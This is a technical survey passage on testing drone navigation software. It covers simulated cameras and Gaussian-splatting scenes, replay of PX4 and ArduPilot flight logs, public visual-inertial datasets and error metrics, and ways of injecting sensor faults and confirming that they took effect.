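Automatic exposure also causes errors. When a drone flies out of a shadow, the image may be too bright for several frames. Pla Guerrero and colleagues note that this is a bigger problem for methods that compare pixel brightness directly than for methods that track distinct features such as corners.

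They also rendered the same simulated flight over Toulouse in clear weather, light rain and fog, and ran their feature-based position software on each version. The position estimates drifted more in rain and fog than in clear weather, starting just after take-off, when the drone was turning quickly. This shows how sensitive the software is to the rendered weather, but finding out whether real fog would cause the same error requires real images.

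### Game engines and scenes rebuilt from photographs

Most camera simulations use game engines, in which artists build a scene from modelled objects and surface textures. They can place a tree anywhere and change the weather. *Zero-Shot UAV Navigation in Forests via Relightable 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) criticises the textures as too clean and repetitive compared with a real forest. *REAP* (2026), a paper on automated parking, makes a similar criticism of a widely used driving simulator.

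Both papers use Gaussian splatting instead, which rebuilds a real place from photographs. The scene consists of a large number of soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. A program adjusts them until the rendered scene matches the photographs. *GRaD-Nav++* (2025), which uses the method for drones, gives the colour of a pixel as:

*C = Σ G(i) · T(i) · c(i)*, with *T(i) = (1 − α(1)) · (1 − α(2)) · … · (1 − α(i−1))*

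*G* describes how strongly blob *i* covers the pixel, *c* is its colour, and *T* is the share of light that passes through the blobs in front of blob *i*, which have opacities *α*. For example, *T* is (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 for a blob behind two others with opacities of 0.6 and 0.5. At each simulation step, the plant model supplies the drone's position and attitude, and the renderer produces the view from there.

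With this method, *GaussGym* reaches 100,000 simulation steps a second on one graphics card, spread over thousands of simulated robots. But the photographs fix the lighting, so a scene photographed at noon keeps its noon shadows. The forest paper addresses this with a version that allows the lighting to change. Views far from the original camera positions can also look wrong. Because the blobs have no solid surface, the simulator needs a separate model of the obstacles to detect collisions. A game engine is therefore still the easier choice for rare situations in places that nobody has photographed.

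Realistic appearance is only an indirect measure of a good camera test. A more direct check is to compare the software's results on real and simulated data, as Mahajan and colleagues did for other sensors. To test a marker detector, a team can take photographs from known positions, render the same views, and compare how often the detector finds the marker and how accurately it locates it. The team should not reuse photographs that helped build the scene, because the renderer has already been fitted to them.

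### Errors with a common cause

Simulators usually generate each sensor's errors independently, but in flight a single cause can affect several sensors at once. When a drone climbs hard, its motors vibrate more, the current in the cables disturbs the magnetometer, and the faster airflow changes the pressure at the barometer. During a landing, the rotors may kick up dust that interferes with the rangefinder and blocks the camera's view.

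Suppose each of three sensors has a large error 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, all three occur together in one reading in a million, or about once in 28 hours at ten readings a second. If hard climbs cause all of them, they occur together 1% of the time, or six seconds of every ten-minute flight. In those seconds, none of the three sensors can correct the others. To reproduce this, the sensor models have to calculate their errors from the same simulated throttle, speed and height.

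## Replaying recorded flights and public datasets

In replay, developers feed sensor data recorded on a real flight to new software and compare the results with the old ones. The recording contains real vibration, glare and satellite errors, including any that nobody thought to put in a sensor model. The recorded drone cannot respond to the new software, which limits what replay can test.

### Messages, timestamps and pace

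PX4 logs the messages that its parts exchange in flight. According to PX4's *ULog File Format*, the logs include sensor readings and internal states such as attitude. To test a new state estimator, the tester replays the sensor readings but leaves out the old estimates, because the new estimator has to calculate its own.

During replay, PX4 adds the same offset to every message's timestamp, so two IMU readings taken 4 milliseconds apart stay 4 milliseconds apart on the computer's clock. PX4 does not shift any other times in a message, so those have to be relative to the main timestamp. ArduPilot's accelerometer log entries contain two times, one for the log entry and one for the measurement, according to ArduPilot's *Onboard Message Log Messages*.

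An estimator that relies only on timestamps for timing gives the same result at any replay speed, so the tester can run it as fast as the computer allows. The results of vision software often depend on replay speed, because it falls behind or skips images when they arrive faster than it can process them. *ForVis* (Kiani, Ataei and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of drone recordings from a forest, reports that the vision program stella_vslam needed 3.9 seconds of computing on a fast workstation for each second of recording from one camera. At the original pace, it would have to skip about three images in four. Letting it finish every image measures its accuracy but hides that it is too slow to use in flight.

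### The replay tools in PX4 and ArduPilot

PX4's *System-wide Replay* describes a general mode and a faster one for the state estimator. In the general mode, the tester lists the messages that PX4 should accept only from the replay program. This mode runs only at the original pace. The estimator mode sets up the list automatically. In a sample run shown on an older page, PX4 replayed 9,917 messages in 2.1 seconds, though they would have taken about 40 seconds to record at 250 messages a second.

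PX4 normally applies the settings stored in the log, including any changes during the flight, but the tester can override them. To find a sensor's delay, for example, the tester can replay one flight with several delay settings and see which gives the smallest innovations.

Gaps in the log make the replay less accurate, and PX4 cannot replay flights that used several copies of the estimator at once. In a forum thread, *EKF2 replay results don't match*, a user of PX4 1.14 reports that a replay with unchanged settings did not reproduce the estimates in the log. Testers would therefore be wise to replay the log with nothing changed first, because if that replay already differs from the flight, they cannot attribute later differences to the new code.

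ArduPilot's tool needs a log recorded with LOG_REPLAY switched on. It writes the original and new estimates into one file so the developer can plot them together. ArduPilot's *Testing with Replay* also describes a script for changes that should not affect the estimates, such as renaming a function. The script compares old and new estimates message by message. In the example, which uses a log from a short SIL flight with fast turns, all 30,166 messages match. If no sensor drops out in that flight, the comparison cannot show whether the change broke the code that handles dropouts.

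### Datasets from EuRoC to ForVis

Researchers compare programs from different teams on public recordings that include ground truth, a separate and more accurate measurement of the drone's path. The best known is ETH Zurich's *EuRoC MAV Dataset* (2016). Its drone flew in a machine hall and a laboratory room, at an average of about 1 m/s according to Antonini (2018). *The TUM VI Benchmark for Evaluating Visual-Inertial Odometry* (Schubert, Goll and colleagues, 2018) presents its recordings as a more varied alternative. They were made with a handheld rig, so they contain no propeller vibration.

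UZH-FPV, from the University of Zurich, consists of racing flights by an expert pilot. *Are We Ready for Autonomous Drone Racing?* describes more than 27 recordings totaling over 10 km, and UZH later added flights at up to 100 km/h. UZH also found an error in the ground-truth rotations, so it temporarily ranked programs by position alone and released new ground truth in 2022.

Most of the newer outdoor datasets use RTK, a form of satellite positioning that corrects its errors with data from a fixed station. These include *AgriLiRa4D* (2025), recorded over farmland, and *PanoAir* (2026), recorded with a panoramic camera. Petrlík and colleagues published the flights they used to test their rotor-speed method. A single RTK receiver cannot measure attitude, so they took the "true" attitude from the autopilot's estimate. Compared with that estimate, a more accurate estimator would appear to be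 wrong.

| Dataset | Sensors | Motion | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuRoC, 2016 | Stereo camera, IMU | 11 indoor flights, 0.9 km | Motion capture or laser tracker, about 1 mm |
| TUM-VI, 2018 | Stereo camera, IMU | 28 handheld recordings, 20 km | Motion capture, only at the start and end |
| UZH-FPV, 2019 | Cameras, event camera (which registers changes in brightness), IMU | Racing, indoors and outdoors | Laser tracker, revised in 2022 |
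| *AgriLiRa4D* | Lidar, radar, IMU | Flat, hilly and terraced fields | RTK-based path |
| *PanoAir* | Panoramic camera, IMU | Varied light, height and speed | RTK |
| Petrlík and colleagues | Lidar, IMU, rotor speeds | Separate flights for hover and each direction | RTK position, autopilot's attitude |
| ForVis, 2026 | Two stereo cameras with IMUs | 12 flights in a meadow, above trees and below them, up to 10 m/s | RTK, about 2 cm on most open-sky flights; unreliable under trees |

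For racing speeds, *On Your Own* (2025) adds six flights by a human pilot, at up to 21 m/s, to another public dataset.

### Two measures of error

Absolute trajectory error (ATE) measures how far the whole estimated path is from the true one. Relative pose error (RPE) measures how much error builds up over a fixed interval. In the notation of *Visual SLAM with DEM Anchoring for Lunar Surface Navigation* (2026), slightly simplified, they are:

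- *ATE = √(Σ |S(p̂(i)) − p(i)|² / N)*
- *RPE = √(Σ |d̂(i) − d(i)|² / (N − Δ))*

Here *p* is the true position at each of *N* points, and *p̂* is the estimated position. The alignment *S* moves the estimated path to fit the true path as closely as possible. The displacement *d* runs from point *i* to point *i + Δ*, measured relative to the drone's attitude at point *i*.

Suppose a drone flies 30 metres in a straight line, and its position estimate jumps ahead by 1 metre between the second and third points:

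| Point | True position | Estimate | Estimate after alignment | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 0 m | −0.5 m | −0.5 m |
| 2 | 10 m | 10 m | 9.5 m | −0.5 m |
| 3 | 20 m | 21 m | 20.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 4 | 30 m | 31 m | 30.5 m | 0.5 m |

The best alignment shifts the estimate back by half a metre, so the ATE is 0.5 m. With Δ = 1, the three steps have errors of 0, 1 and 0 metres, so the RPE is √(1/3) ≈ 0.58 m. If the jump came one step earlier, the RPE would stay the same but the ATE would fall to 0.43 m.

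A drone in flight cannot align its estimated path with the true one, and at the end of this flight its estimate is wrong by a metre, twice the ATE. The discrepancy grows if the alignment also rescales the path, as it usually does for a single camera without an IMU, which cannot determine scale. The ATE in this example would then be only 0.21 m. *SpatialArena* (2026) warns that one such jump can distort the whole alignment and hide part of the error. *A Tutorial on Quantitative Trajectory Evaluation for Visual(-Inertial) Odometry* (Zhang and Scaramuzza, 2018) explains which alignment suits which sensors, but *Comparing Trajectories from Positions Alone* (2026) still found little research on a common procedure. Published ATEs are comparable only if they were calculated with the same alignment.

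### Current results, and whether EuRoC still separates programs

Kiani and colleagues tested seven open-source programs that estimate a drone's position from images, six of which also use IMU data. They ran each program three times for every combination of 12 flights and two cameras, for a total of 504 runs. The table gives the median ATE with the wider-angle camera, an OAK-D Pro W, and the share of runs that failed across both cameras.

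| Program | Meadow | Above trees | Under trees | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-SLAM3 | 0.58 m | 3.72 m | 1.75 m | 6% |
| OKVIS2-X | 0.28 m | 1.24 m | 1.82 m | 0% |
| Basalt | 1.71 m | 1.03 m | 1.96 m | 0% |
| stella_vslam | 1.10 m | 2.54 m | 1.88 m | 7% |
| SVO Pro | 0.62 m | 1.31 m | 1.82 m | 12% |
| OpenVINS | 0.38 m | 1.54 m | 1.88 m | 8% |
| Kimera-VIO | 0.86 m | 8.90 m | 2.32 m | 11% |

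The differences between the programs are clearest in the flights above the trees. The cameras found fewer distinct features there than in the other places, and 20% of runs failed. Only 1% of runs under the trees failed, although Kiani and colleagues conclude that flying there is the hardest case. The programs' similar errors under the trees may come mostly from the ground truth, since the satellite receiver's reported uncertainty there was 1.6 to 2.8 metres.

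The medians also leave out failed runs, which matter most to a drone that has to fly on the estimate. Relative to the distance flown, SVO Pro had the smallest error above the trees, but it failed more often than any other program. OKVIS2-X and Basalt completed all their runs and would be the safer choice. The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that the camera matters more than the program. The OAK-D had fewer failures, 3% against 10%, but in the meadow ORB-SLAM3 and Basalt were more accurate with the other camera.

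On EuRoC, errors are now much smaller. Wizwand's *Visual-Inertial Odometry on EuRoC MAV Hard (V103)*, an automatically compiled table, lists eight programs with errors of 6.9 to 23.8 cm on one of the hard flights. For a medium flight, Wizwand gives 8.3 to 15.2 cm. These second-hand figures suggest that EuRoC can still reveal a weak program but no longer distinguishes between the best ones. Kimera-VIO's error on the hard flight was 7.0 cm, close to the lowest, yet it had the largest error above the trees in ForVis. EuRoC remains useful for testing software on very small processors, and *LEVIO* (2026), which describes such a program, still calls it a challenging standard.

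### Tuning to a known dataset

Developers who test on the same recordings for years gradually fit their software to those recordings. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good settings, and each measured error varies by about 10% by chance. The best of the 20 will look roughly 19% better than average, but that advantage will disappear on the next flight.

Splitting a dataset into training and test flights only partly solves this. *MUSE* (2026) describes EuRoC's flights as limited in number and variety. In its EuRoC experiment, it trains a neural network on four flights and tests it on a fifth, all in the machine hall. *ICD-Net* (2025) uses 547 seconds of UZH-FPV for training and 72 seconds for testing. Such tests can show that a network works on a new path, but they are weak evidence that it works in a new place or on a different drone.

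UZH's *Leader Board* keeps the ground truth of nine flights secret to guard against tuning. Each account may make only one submission, though its owner can change it after seeing the result. A team can apply the same idea to its own logs by setting aside flights from another site and using them only for the final check.

### The recorded drone flies on

*Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) describes a recorded flight in which a PX4 quadrotor in an empty car park steered around a 12-metre cargo container toward a waypoint about 20 metres away. Suppose the drone passed the container on the right, and a developer replays its camera images to a new planner that would pass on the left. If both paths turn 45° from the original heading and the drone flies at 2 m/s, they are 5.7 metres apart after two seconds. The planner commands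 a left turn, but the next images show the drone moving further to the right. From then on, the planner is responding to images from a path it would not have flown, so the replay cannot show whether the drone would have hit the container under its control.

The replay does show the planner's first decision. It can also show whether the software detected the container and estimated the drone's position correctly, since both tasks have a right answer for the recorded path. In Jiang and colleagues' landing system, a replay could confirm that the drone starts its search routine when the marker disappears, but it could not show whether the search would find the marker.

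### Rebuilding the flight in a simulator

One way to close the loop again is to turn the log into a simulated scenario. Sending the recorded commands to a simulated drone is not enough, because its weight and motor power differ slightly from the real ones and it soon leaves the recorded path. Khatiri and colleagues instead keep the mission and search for surroundings that make the simulated drone fly the same path. Their tool, now called Surrealist, works as follows for the container:

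1. It places a 3-metre cube near the direct route and simulates the mission five times.
2. It compares the average path with the recorded one using dynamic time warping, which pairs up points along the two paths and adds up the distances between them.
3. It moves, resizes or rotates the box, initially in steps of 4 metres or 30°, and keeps any change that brings the paths closer.
4. If neither direction helps, it halves the step. After several successes in a row, it doubles it.

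From one starting position, the distance score fell from 384 to 63 on average, and from another it fell from 116 to 59. Repeated simulations of an unchanged scenario differed from each other by 58.5 on average, so the search had little room to lower the score further. At the worst point, the simulated and real paths were still about a metre apart.

The ten searches from each starting position did not all produce the same box. Khatiri and colleagues consider this harmless because the drone's path is nearly the same. That holds for the old software, but a path around the right-hand end of a container shows little about where the left-hand end is. A new planner that turns left may therefore meet a much shorter obstacle than the real one. The scenario would be more reliable if it used measurements of the real obstacle, where available.

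Surrealist can also make a scenario harder. In a second experiment, it moved an extra obstacle until the drone crashed in about a quarter of the simulations and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in most of the others. This search started from an invented mission rather than the rebuilt container flight, so the experiments do not show the full process from a real log to a new failure.

The other approach is to rebuild the scene from the recorded images and render what the camera would have seen from the new path. The plant model must also supply new IMU readings. Fast flight makes reconstruction harder because it blurs the images. *Event-Aided Sharp Radiance Field Reconstruction for Fast-Flying Drones* (2026) uses an event camera to recover sharp scenes from blurred images, and tests this on a quadrotor flying at up to 2 m/s. Its test images come from the same recordings as its training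 images, so the results do not cover the more distant views needed if the planner turns the other way.

### Adding faults to a recording

Testers can also corrupt a recording before replaying it, for example by deleting satellite positions or adding noise. The recording already contains some noise, and the squares of independent errors add together. If a satellite position has an error of 0.3 metres and the tester wants 0.5 metres, the added noise should be √(0.5² − 0.3²) = 0.4 metres.

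This is a good test of whether the estimator rejects bad readings, how far its estimate drifts and how quickly it recovers. Pla Guerrero and colleagues did something similar when they rendered their simulated flight over Toulouse again with a second drone in view. The position estimate drifted further to one side because the software assumes that its surroundings are stationary. The flight path was identical, so the drone's own motion could not have caused the difference.

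But because the path is fixed, replay can't show how a fault would change the flight. If a tester deletes 20 seconds of satellite positions, the recorded drone continues its mission, while a drone in flight might trigger a failsafe and start to land. Similarly, if the recorded drone is holding a height of 10 metres and the tester adds 0.8 metres to every barometer reading, the software with no other height sensor will estimate 10.8 metres while the recorded drone stays at 10. A drone in flight would descend to 9.2 metres to correct the apparent error, and could hit a 9.5-metre tree that the recorded drone cleared.

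## Sensor faults and how they are injected

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system responds. For example, in a closed-loop simulation, a tester can add 0.8 metres to every barometer reading and see whether the drone descends into a tree. An injected fault is an error that a healthy sensor would not make, unlike the noise and bias in an ordinary sensor model.

### Ten faults as operations on a stream

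Let *y(k)* be the *k*-th reading from a healthy sensor, measured at time *t(k)*. It reaches the software at time *a(k)* and carries a timestamp *s(k)*, which should equal *t(k)*. The fault starts at time *t₀*, with the *m*-th reading.

| Fault | Operation | Possible cause | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | *y(k) + n(k)*, with *n* random | A loose mount that lets vibration through | Larger innovations |
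| Constant bias | *y(k) + b* | A hard knock to the IMU | A jump in the innovations when it starts |
| Growing drift | *y(k) + r · (t(k) − t₀)* | A sensor warming up | Comparison with another sensor |
| Stuck value | *y(m)* for every later reading | A sensor chip that has frozen | Identical readings; innovations that grow as the drone moves |
| Dropout | No readings for a period | A broken wire, or a bridge that blocks satellite signals | A timeout |
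| Intermittent data | Each reading lost with probability *p* | A loose connector | A timeout, if a gap lasts long enough |
| Reduced rate | Only every *n*th reading arrives | An overloaded bus or processor | A check on the data rate |
| Delay | Arrival at *a(k) + d* | Slow image processing | Innovations during fast motion |
| Jitter | Arrival at *a(k) + d(k)*, with *d* varying | Other traffic on the same link | Scattered innovations during fast motion |
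| Wrong timestamps | Timestamp *s(k) + e* | Images and timestamps that get out of step | Innovations; timestamps that run backward |

The same physical cause may need to be simulated in different ways. Ice or rain can clog the tube that measures airspeed, and *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors* (2022) models this as a drift. The study adds a fault to each minute of clean flight data, with a random start time and duration. Random timing is useful because the same fault can be harmless in a hover and dangerous in a turn. The study also allows a fault to affect all the rotation rates at once, as a damaged IMU might.

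### Wrong values

Suppose the innovations of a healthy satellite receiver have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. With the innovation gate set to 5 standard deviations, the state estimator rejects a position only if it is more than 2.5 metres from the prediction. If a fault adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the standard deviation of the innovations rises to √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12 metres, and about 97% of the positions still pass. The estimator also gives these positions too much weight, unless the receiver reports that its accuracy has dropped.

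A slow drift can pass the gate indefinitely. In a simplified filter that corrects its position by a fixed fraction *K* of each innovation, the innovation grows until each correction matches the drift since the last reading. It then stays at:

*ν = r · Δt / K*

With five readings a second (*Δt* = 0.2 s), *K* = 0.05 and a drift of 0.5 m/s, the innovation settles at 2 metres, below the 2.5-metre limit. After a minute, the readings are off by 30 metres and the estimate by 28. PX4 checks the receiver for drift only while the drone is stationary. If the drift starts in the air, detecting it requires another source of position or velocity.

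PX4's response to a faulty satellite position depends on a setting. In the default mode, if the estimator has no other source of position, it eventually resets its position to the satellite data, even when the data are wrong. In the dead-reckoning mode, it avoids the reset as long as it has another source of position or velocity, such as optical flow. In either mode, the estimator cannot detect a position that is already wrong when the drone starts up, because there is nothing to compare it with. A tester should therefore inject the fault before take-off as well as in flight.

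IMU faults need a different check because IMU data do not pass through the innovation gate. PX4 can run several estimators at once, each with a different combination of IMU and magnetometer, and use the one whose data agree best. Two IMUs and two magnetometers give four estimators. Comparing them can reveal a sudden change in IMU bias, or an IMU that is stuck or has reached the end of its range. A single estimator is protected against lost IMU data but not against bad data. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter (EKF)* describes a similar scheme with one estimator per IMU. Switching helps only if the other IMU is healthy, so a satellite fault is worth testing together with a biased backup gyroscope.

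Software can easily detect a stuck sensor by counting identical readings. *data validator*, an old copy of PX4's code for checking sensors, contains such a counter. The method works because noise makes a real sensor's readings differ slightly even when the drone is still. A simulated sensor without noise gives identical readings on the ground, so the check can cause a false alarm.

### Missing readings

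A dropout is the easiest fault to notice if it lasts longer than the timeout. PX4 stops using a satellite receiver after two seconds without data and switches to a second receiver if the drone has one. When an accelerometer stops sending data, PX4 reports a timeout and then changes the priority of its sensors, according to error messages in the forum thread *New Simulator Sensor Timeout issue*. The code quoted there allows longer timeouts in HIL mode because the timing is less accurate, so a dropout that triggers a switch in flight might go unnoticed in a HIL test.

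Intermittent data loss may not trigger the timeout, even when much of the data is missing. If a receiver sends five positions a second and each has an independent 50% chance of being lost, a gap of more than two seconds requires ten losses in a row, which takes nearly seven minutes to happen on average. A loose connector is more likely to lose readings in bursts, so the test should specify how long the gaps last as well as how much data is lost.

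Reducing a sensor's data rate has little effect until the rate falls below a minimum. PX4 requires height and magnetometer data at least five times a second, so a barometer slowed from 20 readings a second to 6 still meets the requirement, but one slowed to 4 does not.

### Delay and phase margin

A delay leaves the sensor values unchanged but makes the controller respond to old ones. Like the delays in a HIL rig, it adds phase lag. A delay of *d* seconds adds *ωd* radians of lag to an oscillation of *ω* radians per second.

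This lag matters most at the crossover frequency, where an oscillation comes back around the loop at its original size. The phase margin is the extra lag that the loop can tolerate there. For a loop with a crossover frequency of 15 rad/s and a delay of 40 milliseconds:

- the lag is 15 × 0.040 = 0.6 radians, or about 34°;
- a phase margin of 45° shrinks to 11°, so the drone swings many times after each disturbance;
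- the longest tolerable delay is 45° (0.785 radians) divided by 15 rad/s, or 52 milliseconds.

The same delay has very different effects in other loops. In a rate loop with a crossover frequency of 50 rad/s, a 40-millisecond delay adds 115° of phase lag, more than any usual phase margin. In a position loop with a crossover frequency of 2 rad/s, it adds less than 5°. A drone that tolerates late position data may therefore crash if its gyroscope data is equally late.

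The formula assumes that nothing compensates for the delay, but PX4's estimator does, using the delay set for each sensor. The default for satellite positions is 110 milliseconds, according to a forum thread, *Question About EKF2_GPS_DELAY*. Only the difference between the real delay and the set one causes an error in the estimate.

Jitter is harder to compensate for if the software estimates the measurement time by subtracting a fixed delay from the arrival time. If the delay varies between 0 and 80 milliseconds, the best fixed setting is 40, which still leaves timing errors of up to 40 milliseconds. At 10 m/s, these cause position errors of up to 0.4 metres. An accurate timestamp from the sensor would avoid the problem.

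### An old position that passes the gate

If a satellite position arrives 0.2 seconds later than the estimator assumes while the drone flies at 10 m/s, the position is 2 metres behind the drone. With an innovation standard deviation of 0.5 metres, this error is four standard deviations, so the estimator rejects the position if its gate is set to 3 standard deviations and accepts it if the gate is set to 5.

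With the wider gate, the estimate gradually falls up to 2 metres behind the real drone, and the innovations shrink as the gap grows. When the estimate reaches the corner of the planned route, the drone is already 2 metres past it. If there is a wall just beyond the corner, the drone may hit it without having rejected any readings.

A 0.2-second delay in position data is undetectable in a hover, because the old position is still correct. The resulting error exceeds the gate of 5 only if the drone flies faster than 2.5 m / 0.2 s = 12.5 m/s. A delay test should therefore include fast straight flight, hard braking and turns.

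A longer delay is not always a harder test of the same code. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026), a paper on self-driving cars, delays camera images on purpose and treats an image as lost if its delay exceeds what the vision software can handle. Beyond that limit, the test is of missing images, which the software may handle better than images that are slightly too old.

### Ingenuity's sixth flight

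NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity had a timestamp fault during a flight on May 22, 2021, which its chief pilot, Håvard Grip, describes in *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. Ingenuity was flying 10 metres above the ground at 4 m/s, and its camera took 30 pictures of the ground each second. For each picture, the navigation software used the timestamp to predict where features on the ground should appear, then compared this prediction with the picture to correct its estimates of position, velocity and attitude.

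About 54 seconds into one of Ingenuity's flights, a glitch lost one picture. All later pictures arrived with wrong timestamps, so the software kept correcting errors that did not exist. The helicopter tilted back and forth for the rest of the flight, at times by more than 20°, but landed safely within about 5 metres of its target.

NASA does not give the size of the timestamp error. If it was one picture interval, or 33 milliseconds, the helicopter, flying at 4 m/s, moved 13 cm in that time. Rotation could have had a larger effect. At an assumed 50°/s, the camera would have turned 1.7°, which shifts its view of the ground by 29 cm from a height of 10 metres. Each swing would then have produced new apparent errors, and correcting for them could have kept the helicopter swinging.

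Grip credits the safe landing partly to a generous stability margin, which the engineers had designed to cover timing errors too. The software also did not use the camera during the last part of the descent, so the oscillation stopped before touchdown.

An ordinary dropout test could easily have missed this fault. If a tester deletes one picture together with its timestamp, every later picture still has the right time, and the estimator only has to handle a 67-millisecond gap. To reproduce the fault that occurred on Mars, the tester has to shift the timestamps of all later pictures or drop a picture at the point where the software matches pictures with timestamps.

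### PX4's failure command

PX4 has a command for injecting faults, which testers can type into a console or send from a script. After they set the parameter SYS_FAILURE_EN, "failure gps off" stops the satellite data and "failure gps ok" restores it. Adding a number to the command selects one of several sensors of the same type.

As of November 2026, PX4's *System Failure Injection* lists these faults as taking effect:

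| Sensor | Gazebo | SIH | Gazebo Classic | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope, accelerometer | off, stuck, wrong, garbage, drift | same | same | same |
| Magnetometer, barometer, rangefinder | off, stuck | same | same | same |
| Satellite receiver | off, stuck, wrong | same | same | same |
| Airspeed sensor | off, stuck, wrong | none | off, wrong | none |
| Visual-inertial odometry | off, stuck | none | off | none |

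The fault type "wrong" adds a constant bias to gyroscope and accelerometer readings, "garbage" adds random noise and "drift" adds a growing bias. The tester sets the size of each with a parameter. These three types belong to PX4's development version, 2.0, which also lets a pilot trigger faults on a real drone with a switch on the remote control.

The syntax also includes "slow", "delayed" and "intermittent", but none appears in the list of faults that take effect. PX4's older guide *Simulate Failsafes* gives intermittent satellite data as an example of what the command can simulate, so a tester who follows it may plan a test that the current software cannot run. To simulate delays like those in the examples above, the tester has to alter the data some other way, such as with a program between the simulator and PX4.

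The satellite receiver's "wrong" fault changes the reported type of position fix and the reported jamming state, but not the position. It can test how PX4 responds when a receiver reports poor quality, but not whether the estimator rejects a position that is 50 metres off.

The most serious problem is that PX4 can accept a fault that the simulator never applies. PX4 rejects a combination of component and fault type only if no part of PX4 and no simulator supports it. Suppose a team uses SIH to test what happens when visual-inertial odometry fails. PX4 accepts the command because Gazebo supports that fault, but SIH ignores it. The drone completes its mission and the test passes, even though no fault was injected. An older edition of PX4's *System Failure Injection* describes many fault types as missing and returning an "unsupported" message, which at least made the gap obvious.

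### ArduPilot's simulation parameters

ArduPilot instead injects faults through simulation parameters that the tester can change during a flight. The names below come from a 2024 copy of *SITL.cpp*, the source file that defines them. Newer versions have renamed the GPS parameters, most of which now begin with SIM_GPS1.

| Fault | Example parameters |
|---|---|
| Added noise | SIM_GYR1_RND, SIM_BARO_RND |
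| Constant bias | SIM_ACC1_BIAS, SIM_GYR1_BIAS |
| Growing drift | SIM_BARO_DRIFT |
| Sudden jump | SIM_GPS_GLITCH, SIM_BARO_GLITCH |
| Stuck value | SIM_BARO_FREEZE |
| Dropout | SIM_GPS_DISABLE, SIM_MAG1_FAIL |
| Intermittent data | SIM_GPS_BYTELOSS |
| Reduced rate | SIM_GPS_HZ, SIM_FLOW_RATE |
| Delay | SIM_GPS_LAG_MS, SIM_BARO_DELAY, SIM_MAG_DELAY |
| Jitter in the main loop | SIM_TIME_JITTER |

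These parameters cover several timing faults that PX4's command does not. The simulated satellite receiver has a default delay of 100 milliseconds. If the estimator allows for that delay, raising it to 300 milliseconds reproduces the earlier example, in which the position is 0.2 seconds too old. No parameter in the list shifts only a sensor's timestamps, so reproducing a fault like Ingenuity's would require changing the code.

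SIM_GPS_BYTELOSS removes a percentage of individual bytes, and one missing byte can spoil a whole message. If each message has 100 bytes and 1% of bytes are lost, only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of messages arrive intact, so even a 1% setting removes most of the data.

ArduPilot's simulated faults do not change everything a real fault would. In the forum thread *Is it possible to simulate HDOP error(degradation) in SITL?*, a user tried six satellite parameters, including noise, jamming and the number of satellites. The receiver's reported HDOP, a measure of how well the satellites are spread across the sky, stayed at 1.21. A failsafe that relies on this figure would not trigger in such a test.

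A fault injected in one test can also persist into the next. ArduPilot stores changed parameters in a file and loads them again after a restart. If a tester freezes the barometer and forgets to reset it, the barometer will still be frozen in the next flight meant to be fault-free. Starting each test with the option that wipes stored parameters prevents this.

### Injecting at the driver, message or estimator level

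Where a fault is injected determines which code must handle it. At the driver level, the tester alters a reading as the software takes it from the sensor. *Avis* (2021), a tool for finding bugs in drone software, adds a hook to the function that reads each sensor. When a sensor is supposed to fail, the hook overwrites the reading and runs the autopilot's own error-handling code. This can expose bugs in that code, which would not run if the tester only withheld the data at a later stage. PX4's fault-injection command injects most sensor faults in a layer that all drivers of the same sensor type share, so it tests less of each individual driver.

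At the message level, the tester changes or removes readings as they pass between programs or between parts of the autopilot. This bypasses the driver but still tests the estimator and its innovation gate. It also tests the choice between duplicate sensors, but only if the fault enters before the autopilot makes that choice. PX4, for example, puts each satellite receiver's data in a separate message, selects one receiver, and passes its data on in a message called vehicle_gnss. If the tester corrupts one receiver's message, PX4 may switch to the other receiver. Corrupting vehicle_gnss makes the drone appear less robust than it is, because switching receivers cannot help.

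At the estimator level, the tester changes the estimated position, velocity or attitude directly. If the barometer is the only height sensor and the tester adds 4 metres to its reading at the driver or message level, the estimator's gate of 3 standard deviations may reject the reading at first, so the drone stays at its height. If the tester adds the 4 metres to the estimated height instead, the controller makes the drone descend by 4 metres. This does not test whether the estimator would have caught the fault, but it quickly shows how large an error the mission can tolerate. The team can then test whether any realistic sensor fault produces an error of that size.

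### Confirming that the fault took effect

Testers can check directly whether a fault was injected by comparing the sensor's readings with the true values from the simulator. ArduPilot's log keeps the true values under the name SIM, according to a reply in the forum thread *Ardupilot sitl gps json*. An accepted command does not show that the fault was injected. PX4's *FailureInjection (UORB message)* describes a message that lists up to four active faults, but it records what the tester requested, not what the simulator did.

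The difference between the sensor reading and the true value should match the fault's formula. A bias appears as a step of size *b*, and a drift as a line with slope *r*. A dropout leaves a gap in the timestamps. The tester can confirm a delay by shifting the true curve in time until it best fits the readings, but only if the drone was moving.

The tester then has to check that the fault reached the estimator. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* describes a logged ratio for each sensor that shows how close its innovations are to the limit. Values above 1 mean rejection, and values below 0.3 are typical in flight with good sensors. The old satellite position in the earlier example, at four-fifths of the limit, would stand out in the log even though the estimator accepts it. For IMU faults, PX4's *SensorsStatusImu (UORB message)* gives each IMU's difference from the average. The value for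 the primary IMU is always zero, so a tester who injects a fault into the primary IMU and checks only that value will wrongly conclude that nothing happened.

A fault can also appear in the readings without affecting the flight. With ArduPilot's AHRS_EKF_TYPE set to 10, which bypasses the Kalman filter, the autopilot keeps its position estimate even when the satellite receiver is switched off. It helps to fly the same mission twice with the same seed, once with the fault and once without. If the two flights are identical, either the software handled the fault perfectly or the fault never reached it. Repeating the test with an absurdly large fault, such as a gyroscope bias of 100°/s on every IMU, usually shows which explanation is right.

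An automated test should make these checks itself and count a run without a confirmed fault as invalid, not as a pass. Yuan and Kurdahi discard driving tests in which the fault fails to trigger, and also those in which it triggers but doesn't make the car drive worse. The second rule suits their purpose of generating demanding tests, but a team that used it to judge a drone's reliability would throw out every run in which the software handled the fault well.

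## Fault-injection experiments and automatic searches for failures

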